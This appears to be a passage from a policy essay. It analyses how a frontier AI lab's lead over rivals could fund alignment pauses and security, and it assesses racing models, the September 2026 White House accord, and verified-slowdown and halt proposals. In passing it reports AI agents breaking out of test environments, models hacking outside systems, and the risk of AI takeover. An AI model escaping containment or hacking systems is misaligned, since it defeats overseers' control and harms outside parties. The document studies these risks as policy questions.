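Suppose such a leader wants to pause for four months of alignment work and accept a two-month slowdown to install strong security. It also wants to be three months ahead while it negotiates, and to keep one month for the period after it hands development over to AI systems. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains the need for that last month. It describes a strategy for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead, in which the company uses most of its lead for the pause and keeps the rest so that the AI systems that take over have time to proceed safely.

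| Use | Months of lead | Whether it can overlap with another use |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for alignment work | 4 | Security work can happen at the same time |
| Slowdown for strong security | 2 | Yes, if the leader installs it during the pause |
| Lead still in hand for negotiations | 3 | Not with the pause, which uses up months |
| Reserve after the handover to AI systems | 1 | Yes, if the reserve for negotiations is still there |
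| **Total if nothing overlaps** | **10** | |
| **Total with as much overlap as possible** | **7** | |

The leader's six-month lead is long enough for any one of these uses, but together they need ten months, or seven if they overlap. The leader must shorten the pause, negotiate from a weaker position or get the rival to slow down.

Security and alignment work can be done together during a pause, because new security rules cannot slow capability research that has already stopped. Anthropic planned to use its delay in November 2026 for both. But rules that stay in force after the pause will keep slowing researchers down, and moving the model to an isolated network may interrupt the people studying it.

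Diplomats can also meet during a pause, since they don't need the company's chips or engineers. But the leader's bargaining power depends on its remaining lead, which shrinks while it pauses to do alignment work. A leader that is six months ahead when the pause and talks begin is only two months ahead four months later, so a rival can improve its position by stalling. The leader would do better to negotiate before the pause, or to get an early promise that both sides will slow down while they talk.

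Activities that happen at the same time may still compete for compute. If the company in Gan's model moves all its capability compute to safety, its researchers learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual. If it instead uses 25% of its total compute for security, for example by having AI systems search its software for flaws, the researchers still learn 1.7 times as fast as usual.

Safety research therefore loses almost half its compute but slows by only a fifth. If Gan's assumption about diminishing returns is right, the leader can divide its chips among its safeguards much more easily than it can divide the months of its lead.

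The leader also cannot use the same months of its lead for both an early pause and a late one. *Slowing AI* advises anyone who slows AI development now to preserve as much lead as possible, so that they can still slow it later.

### Six-month leads that differ in safety

The effect of a lead depends on where it comes from as well as its length, so two leaders that are equally far ahead can have very different amounts of time to prepare.

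Suppose a leader is 12 months away from a dangerous level of capability and its rival is 15 months away, so the leader will get there three months ahead. That lead could grow to six months if the leader went faster, if something slowed the rival, or if both slowed down.

| What changes | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead at the leader's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
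| The rival slows by a sixth | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| The leader speeds up by a third | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| Both speed up by a third | Month 9 | Month 11 | About 2 months |
| Both halve their speed | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |

A leader that stops at the dangerous level and uses its whole lead has until its rival reaches that level to solve alignment. With a six-month lead, that deadline can fall after 15, 18 or 30 months. A leader that sprints gets no extra time in total, and if its rival speeds up just as much in response, the leader loses almost four months.

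Sprinting may still have some value. It gives researchers six months instead of three with a system at the dangerous level, and they may learn more from that system than from weaker ones. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how the rival reacts and whether the leader really stops.

Policies to slow AI also differ in how they affect the lead. According to *Slowing AI*, a temporary ban on the largest training runs would let smaller developers catch up, while a higher price for compute would slow everyone by about the same amount. Limiting the spread of ideas would mainly slow the followers. A government that judged these policies only by their effect on the lead would favour limiting the spread of ideas, even if another policy gave everyone more time.

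Security can also change the effect of a slowdown. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a case in which American companies coordinate well but guard their models badly, and Chinese progress depends mostly on what leaks out. If the American companies slow down early, there is less to steal and China slows down as well, so the delay is "basically free". American companies might then do best to move only as fast as China could by itself. Their lead would look short while the leaks continued, but they would have more time than it suggests. Poor security would still be undesirable, since someone could steal the most dangerous model at the end.

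Gan's model gives an even stronger reason to doubt lead size as a measure of safety. When three evenly matched labs race through the period of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they chose their research speed together, it would be about 4%. They would choose that slower speed even without an agreement if each lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because no lab could then get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. The labs are level with or without publication, but they go slower with it because there is no reward for arriving first.

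Open releases are less reassuring in practice than in Gan's analysis, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. Gan also assumes that labs want to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy their own stakes, so the result doesn't extend to a gang that wants to misuse an AI model.

In ChinAI, Ding says more generally that he isn't convinced a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and he calls this an important assumption for researchers to examine. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding teams to a race can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability. This gives his doubt little support, because the finding concerns the number of teams, not how far ahead the leader is. In the same model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful if all the teams know one another's capabilities.

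Ding's doubt is still reasonable, because Anthropic supports the assumption mainly with reasoning about incentives, and models of racing give conflicting results about it. But he gives no evidence that a larger lead would make AI more dangerous. His argument shifts the burden of proof to those who want a longer lead for safety.

A longer lead still leaves more room for a pause if the leader, the rival and the time until dangerous systems arrive are the same. Comparing leads is misleading when those factors differ too.

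### Concern about risk as the shared cause

Leaders who worry about AI may be more willing to pause, spend more on security and alignment, and try harder to reach an agreement. Their concern could therefore link the four safeguards even if the lead had no effect on them. If the 80% and 20% in the calculation at the start were instead the chances that leaders are and are not worried enough, all four safeguards would still fail together 8.2% of the time, but lengthening the lead would not help.

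Concern about AI's dangers can also lengthen the lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that a company use its AI systems to demonstrate the dangers, so that governments become willing to sacrifice more to gain time. A worried government might then slow foreign rivals and also regulate its own companies more strictly. An observer who saw the lead grow as safety improved might wrongly conclude that the longer lead had caused the improvement.

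Most plans need both a lead and a developer that is concerned about safety. The company strategy in the roadmap lists a responsible leader and a lead of 1 to 12 months as separate assumptions. Dung and Mai similarly describe a low "willingness or capability" to make sacrifices for safety. A lead mainly affects how much a developer can do for safety, while concern affects how much it chooses to do.

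In this example, joint failures fall most when the condition less likely to hold is guaranteed. Suppose instead that the lead is long enough with probability 0.8 and the leader is concerned enough with probability 0.5, independently. Each safeguard fails 5% of the time if both conditions hold and 80% of the time otherwise, so all four fail together in about 25% of cases. Guaranteeing a long enough lead reduces this to 20%, while guaranteeing a concerned enough leader reduces it to 8%. If the two probabilities were swapped, guaranteeing the lead would help more.

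Even a leader that is concerned about safety may fail. The roadmap assumes that its responsible company would slow down for several months but would also accept a large risk of an AI takeover to improve its chances of winning, and it describes a takeover as arguably the most likely outcome. It also considers a company that stops developing stronger models, lets a rival overtake it and gives its safety research to the new leader. This would require a great deal of concern about safety but no lead. The roadmap expects chief executives to resist it because they want to stay ahead.

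Concern about safety and the size of the lead may also influence each other. A company that feels comfortably ahead can take warnings more seriously than one that feels threatened, which has a reason to dismiss them. A shrinking lead would then weaken the safeguards partly by making leaders less concerned, and it would be hard to say which of the two was the real cause.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

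The most useful cases are those where only one possible cause changes. For example, a rival might catch up unexpectedly while everything else stays the same. If the size of the lead is the cause, the leader will then shorten its safety tests, put off security work and become less willing to pause. If its level of concern is the cause, its behaviour should barely change.

An accident provides the opposite test, because it can raise concern without lengthening anyone's lead. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents while its rivals were close behind, which suggests that concern can prompt a pause even when the lead is small. The safeguards also don't always fail together, since OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July but was still willing to pause.

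The American rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips from 19 November 2026 could provide another test. If it slows Chinese developers in 2027, and American companies then spend longer on safety without a new accident to prompt them, that would support the explanation based on lead size. The timing so far is inconclusive, because Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after the rule, but OpenAI had already paused more than once by then.

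To test whether the source of a lead matters, researchers would have to compare leads of similar length that arose differently. If it does matter, a leader whose rival lost access to chips should be more careful than one that gained the same lead by speeding up and provoked its rival into speeding up too. If both were equally careful, the length of a lead would be a better guide to the leader's caution than critics of that measure think.

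Such comparisons need information that companies rarely publish. Each month, outside evaluators could record how far ahead a company believes it is, how much compute and how many staff it assigns to safety, and which security projects it postpones. Minutes of decisions to release or delay a model would show whether executives were thinking about rivals or accidents.

Even with good records, we might not be able to tell how much each cause contributes. In Gan's model, where every number is known, labs race partly because the winner gets a prize and partly because each lab bears only a share of the danger it adds. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between the risk when labs race and the risk when they choose a speed together. But the prize explains only 65% of that gap when its effect is averaged over both orders of removing the two causes. The effects of concern and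 the lead could be just as hard to separate, and there are only a handful of frontier companies to compare.

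## Building a larger lead, saving it, or binding rivals instead

Governments and companies have to act before anyone knows how much of the danger comes from a short lead. They can try to enlarge the lead, save it for the most dangerous period, or limit every competitor's speed so that the lead matters less. The earlier example, in which the lead is too short 20% of the time and all four safeguards fail together 8.2% of the time, provides one way to compare these responses.

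### Enlarging the lead

If the United States cut the chance of a short lead from 20% to 10%, all four safeguards would fail together 4.1% of the time, half as often. That is the best case for plans such as Anthropic's, which aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it is most plausible if the extra months come from slowing the follower. But if the follower reacts by spending more or stealing more, the chance of a short lead might rise to 30%, and all four would then fail together 12% of the time.

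A larger lead may also relax the competitors less than its supporters hope. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs competing for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Gan's formulas imply the following gains for a lab that reaches the end of the race a month sooner, counting only its better odds of winning the prize:

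| Leader's head start over two level rivals | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's gain from a month | Each rival's gain from a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 55% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 2 years | 75% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

In Gan's model, a lab with a year's lead still has more than four fifths of its original incentive to hurry, and its rivals have even more of theirs. Arriving first helps but doesn't settle who wins, because customers may switch to a later product. If the first lab to arrive always took the whole prize, a leader that was safely ahead would gain nothing by going faster.

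A country that enlarges its lead therefore still relies on that lead for all four safeguards, and on its rivals not reacting too strongly.

### Saving the lead

A leader can do much of its safety and security work before the decisive period, so that it needs fewer months later. Suppose this early work reduced the failure rate of alignment, security and pausing from 80% to 50% when the lead is short. All four safeguards would then fail together only 2% of the time, even with the same lead.

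Strong security is a good thing to start early because it takes so long to build. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the government should also invest in equipment for verifying agreements, require companies to reveal more about how they train models, and build its own ability to evaluate them. These measures would slow American developers only a little, and most would be useful whether or not China later agreed to a deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* also argues for planning ahead, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

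Companies can also decide in advance which test results should make them pause training, which is easier before billions of dollars depend on the decision. But a condition that executives can overrule provides little protection. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside body with the power to enforce the condition would make it more reliable.

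The main risk of saving the lead is that the leader may recognise the decisive period too late, because it has to rely on its own tests to identify it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. It also points out that once a system can do much of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough. People could use that system to find methods that need fewer chips, so governments would also have to control how people use existing models.

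### Why a common rule slows labs more than one lab's restraint

When Gan's three labs are level, a lab that arrives a month sooner gains 2.5% from better odds and another 0.25% from collecting its reward earlier. Waiting a month reduces only its own third of the industry's total hazard, so it will wait only if a month's delay by all three labs would lower that total by at least 0.083.

A shared rule sets the same research speed for all three labs. They wait together and no lab's odds change, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by just 0.0025. The labs take 69 months to get through the period of rapid progress instead of 18.

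| | Share of compute for capability research | Time to get through the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common pace | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that lab, 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

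A single lab that slows to the common pace achieves only 27% of the risk reduction the rule would bring. Its rivals slow a little, but Gan's formula for arrival times implies that they still finish after about 20 months. A pledge by all three labs to keep the common pace would not hold without enforcement either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

In the same model, labs that immediately published all their capability findings would settle on the slower pace without a rule, but late or partial publication would bring back some of the racing.

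The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The 18 months and the 75% are scenario inputs, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. Each lab must choose one research share for the whole period and keep 5% of its compute for safety. Labs care only about what they own at the end, so they lose no revenue by waiting. Gan also assumes the danger ends once the labs get through the period.

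The benefit of waiting comes from safety research. If the labs learned nothing from that research, they wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, a much smaller improvement than in the 75% case.

Gan's comparison also leaves out foreign competitors, which are the main reason an American rule could not extend the period to 69 months. If such a rule can delay American labs by no more than the year or so that China would need to catch up, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. A rule that binds one country's companies lets them use their country's whole lead, but the size of that lead still limits how long they can delay.

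Kokotajlo nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. As a tentative first step, he suggested making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guessed this would slow progress by 25% to 50%, and he expected China to catch up only a little, since its progress would slow too.

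### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six American companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

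Under the accord, each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The company should also keep its models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
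- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though its text allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, according to Basu. Amodei, who had called earlier that month for companies to slow down, told reporters it was only "a start".

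The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it leaves the race unchanged. A lab that passes every audit still gains just as much by arriving a month sooner, and making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

Audits can still make the race less dangerous. If they led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would race harder in response by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the chance would be about 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

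Gan doesn't model how well auditors would catch particular failures, such as agents that break out of a test environment. Several signatories had such incidents in 2026, and preventing them is worthwhile even if nobody slows down. The same auditors could check whether companies kept to a speed limit, if a government set one. Companies that agreed on a limit among themselves might face challenges under competition law, although Gan argues that standards for the pace of research differ from agreements to fix prices or output.

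### How the verified slowdown in *AI 2040* would work

*AI 2040* extends the common rule to China. It assumes that neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. According to *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, countries declare their compute and stop training new models while they negotiate, then later resume training under joint rules.

To check on compute, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would find existing chips from sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. The chips would then go into licensed data centres open to the other side's inspectors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips and have the monitoring technology ready in one to two years.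 The monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

A country might still use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This fits its rule of thumb that ten times the compute makes an explosion five times as fast. By that rule, an explosion that takes one year with all the chips would take about 19 years with 1.5% of them.

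Kokotajlo argues that people who fear secret projects should worry even more about the present race. If a hidden data centre with 1% of the chips could produce superintelligence in two years, companies with far more chips could probably do it within months.

The plan's second kind of check is total research transparency. Companies would continuously publish their training methods, model designs and experiments, but keep customers' conversations and model weights secret. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could race between visits or disguise dangerous work as harmless safety research. Rival companies reading the published research would have the skill and the motive to expose this.

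In a Planned Obsolescence post, an evaluator at METR writes that METR had to justify in advance why each question it asked companies was relevant to the risk, which left little room to find problems it hadn't thought of. A friend of the evaluator compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors. The evaluator thinks full transparency would make alignment far easier to regulate, but admits that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

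Losing that lead is part of the plan's purpose. Other companies and countries are meant to catch up, so that no single company or government controls all of the strongest AI. The two governments would raise a shared limit on capability, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI systems matched the best human experts. Those systems would do years of alignment research before anyone built superintelligence, and the pause could continue if the research failed.

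Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. In a race, a careful developer may avoid an error that its rival makes, but under a shared limit, one mistaken decision can let every developer make the same error at once. Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of their plan or something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and he estimates about a 15% chance that it would still end in total catastrophe.

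### Compute that piles up during a deal

The deal in *AI 2040* restricts research but lets countries keep building data centres. Forethought warns that the stockpiled chips would make a new race much faster if the deal collapsed. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040 after compute had grown another hundredfold. A country that broke the deal could also immediately adopt the many published methods that regulators had left unused because they were too dangerous.

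A commenter on Forethought's essay doubted that a year of progress could shrink to a day, because an experiment that takes a week still takes a week with more chips. This is a good objection to the most extreme figure, but even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to react.

*AI 2040* anticipates this problem and proposes letting each side destroy the data centres that the other built after the deal. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then seize or destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's home territory.

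Forethought has three doubts about this threat. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The country breaking the deal might have disabled the codes or prepared to defend its data centres. And the other country might decide not to carry out the threat.

Forethought considers the last problem the most serious. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here the fear of retaliation would protect the country that broke the deal. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and could expect to lose its own in return. By then, these might make up most of both economies.

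In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo answered similar concerns by saying that the cost is meant to be high, so that governments don't use the threat in an ordinary trade dispute. He expects a country to carry out the threat if it believes a rival is about to overpower it. He concedes that governments might hold back if they thought a project was probably safe, and that they could be wrong. He still prefers this arrangement to the present race, because the world would have had several years to study the danger and scrutinise the developer's case.

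Even a fairly reliable deal may not help if its collapse leaves everyone much worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal has a 10% chance of collapsing, half the chance that the lead is too short in the original example. Each safeguard fails 5% of the time while the deal holds and 95% of the time after it collapses. Overall, all four safeguards fail together 8.1% of the time, about as often as without a deal. If a collapse is no worse than a short lead, they fail together 4.1% of the time. Negotiators therefore need to plan for the end of a deal as well as its beginning.

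Forethought suggests that countries ban new data centres and chip factories instead, and let training methods improve slowly. If such a deal collapsed, there would be no stockpile of chips to use, and building one would take time. Governments could also allow more chips later, which would be much easier than destroying chips they already had.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent a training method and because he suspects that new kinds of AI cause more alignment problems than larger numbers of familiar systems. Extra chips could also cover the alignment tax, since a country with plenty of them could use the safest way to build a system even if it needed ten times the compute.

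Both versions would leave a country safe only as long as the deal held, and the deal in *AI 2040* would also weaken the United States for any later race. According to Forethought, the US share of the world's AI compute in the scenario falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. By then China also knows all the published methods. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

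### Halting the development of stronger AI

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead an international halt. They accept that this would give up the American lead. If the United States paused alone, they think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without worldwide enforcement, they think someone else would probably reach the present frontier in a couple of years.

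The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

Limits on training would not be enough if methods kept improving. If efficiency continued to triple each year, as it has historically, then after about 4.2 years a run small enough to need no approval could match one that reached the limit when the agreement began. A sudden discovery like the transformer, which reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, could make this happen sooner. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, but allow safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars.

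They think governments could enforce the research ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Countries that broke the agreement would face sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their projects. The halt would last until it was safe to end, which might take decades. The criteria for ending it could include a record of several years in which researchers had solved alignment problems.

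The proposal keeps existing chips and lets factories make more, so people can continue using today's AI. Forethought's concern about stockpiles therefore also applies, although a country that broke the agreement would be left with older methods because of the research ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might give the world a decade or more to respond to a violation, but they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough without this step.

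While a halt lasts, the size of the lead is almost irrelevant, but a halt requires governments to stay worried about superintelligence for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with information sharing and building up to the full agreement. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, an *AI 2040* co-author said that a full shutdown was a serious proposal and might even be better than that plan.

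### Who decides and who can watch

Any rule that binds rivals has to give someone the power to interpret it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that the plan gives many details about destroying data centres but no procedure for settling disagreements before it comes to that. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree.

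The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at its rival's mercy on those terms. A country that depended less on AI chips might start the mutual destruction to gain an advantage. Experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify it. The critic also doubts that China, which leads in many other industries, would see a lead of about eight months as a reason to accept such an invasive deal.

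One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The author thought transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than the present race, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it came up. The author agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but added that the United States might then be more eager for a deal.

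The monitoring could also let governments watch their own citizens. Under *AI 2040*, inspectors could read what passes through the data centres, and most businesses and political campaigns would by then rely on AI. The critic notes that only 100,000 H100s' worth of compute would come with a full promise not to store users' conversations, while up to 100 billion H100s' worth would come without one. The author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use and without its ban on open-weight models. The author also argued that the other plans short of a shutdown would allow worse surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would see less of how they trained it.

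Scher and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that the halt they propose would help authoritarian governments. They admit that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but expect that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest limiting each authority's powers and having several countries share control. But domestic privacy is harder to protect than the deal itself. The United States and China would each have a reason to report the other for secretly training a model, but much less reason to object if both read their own citizens' conversations.
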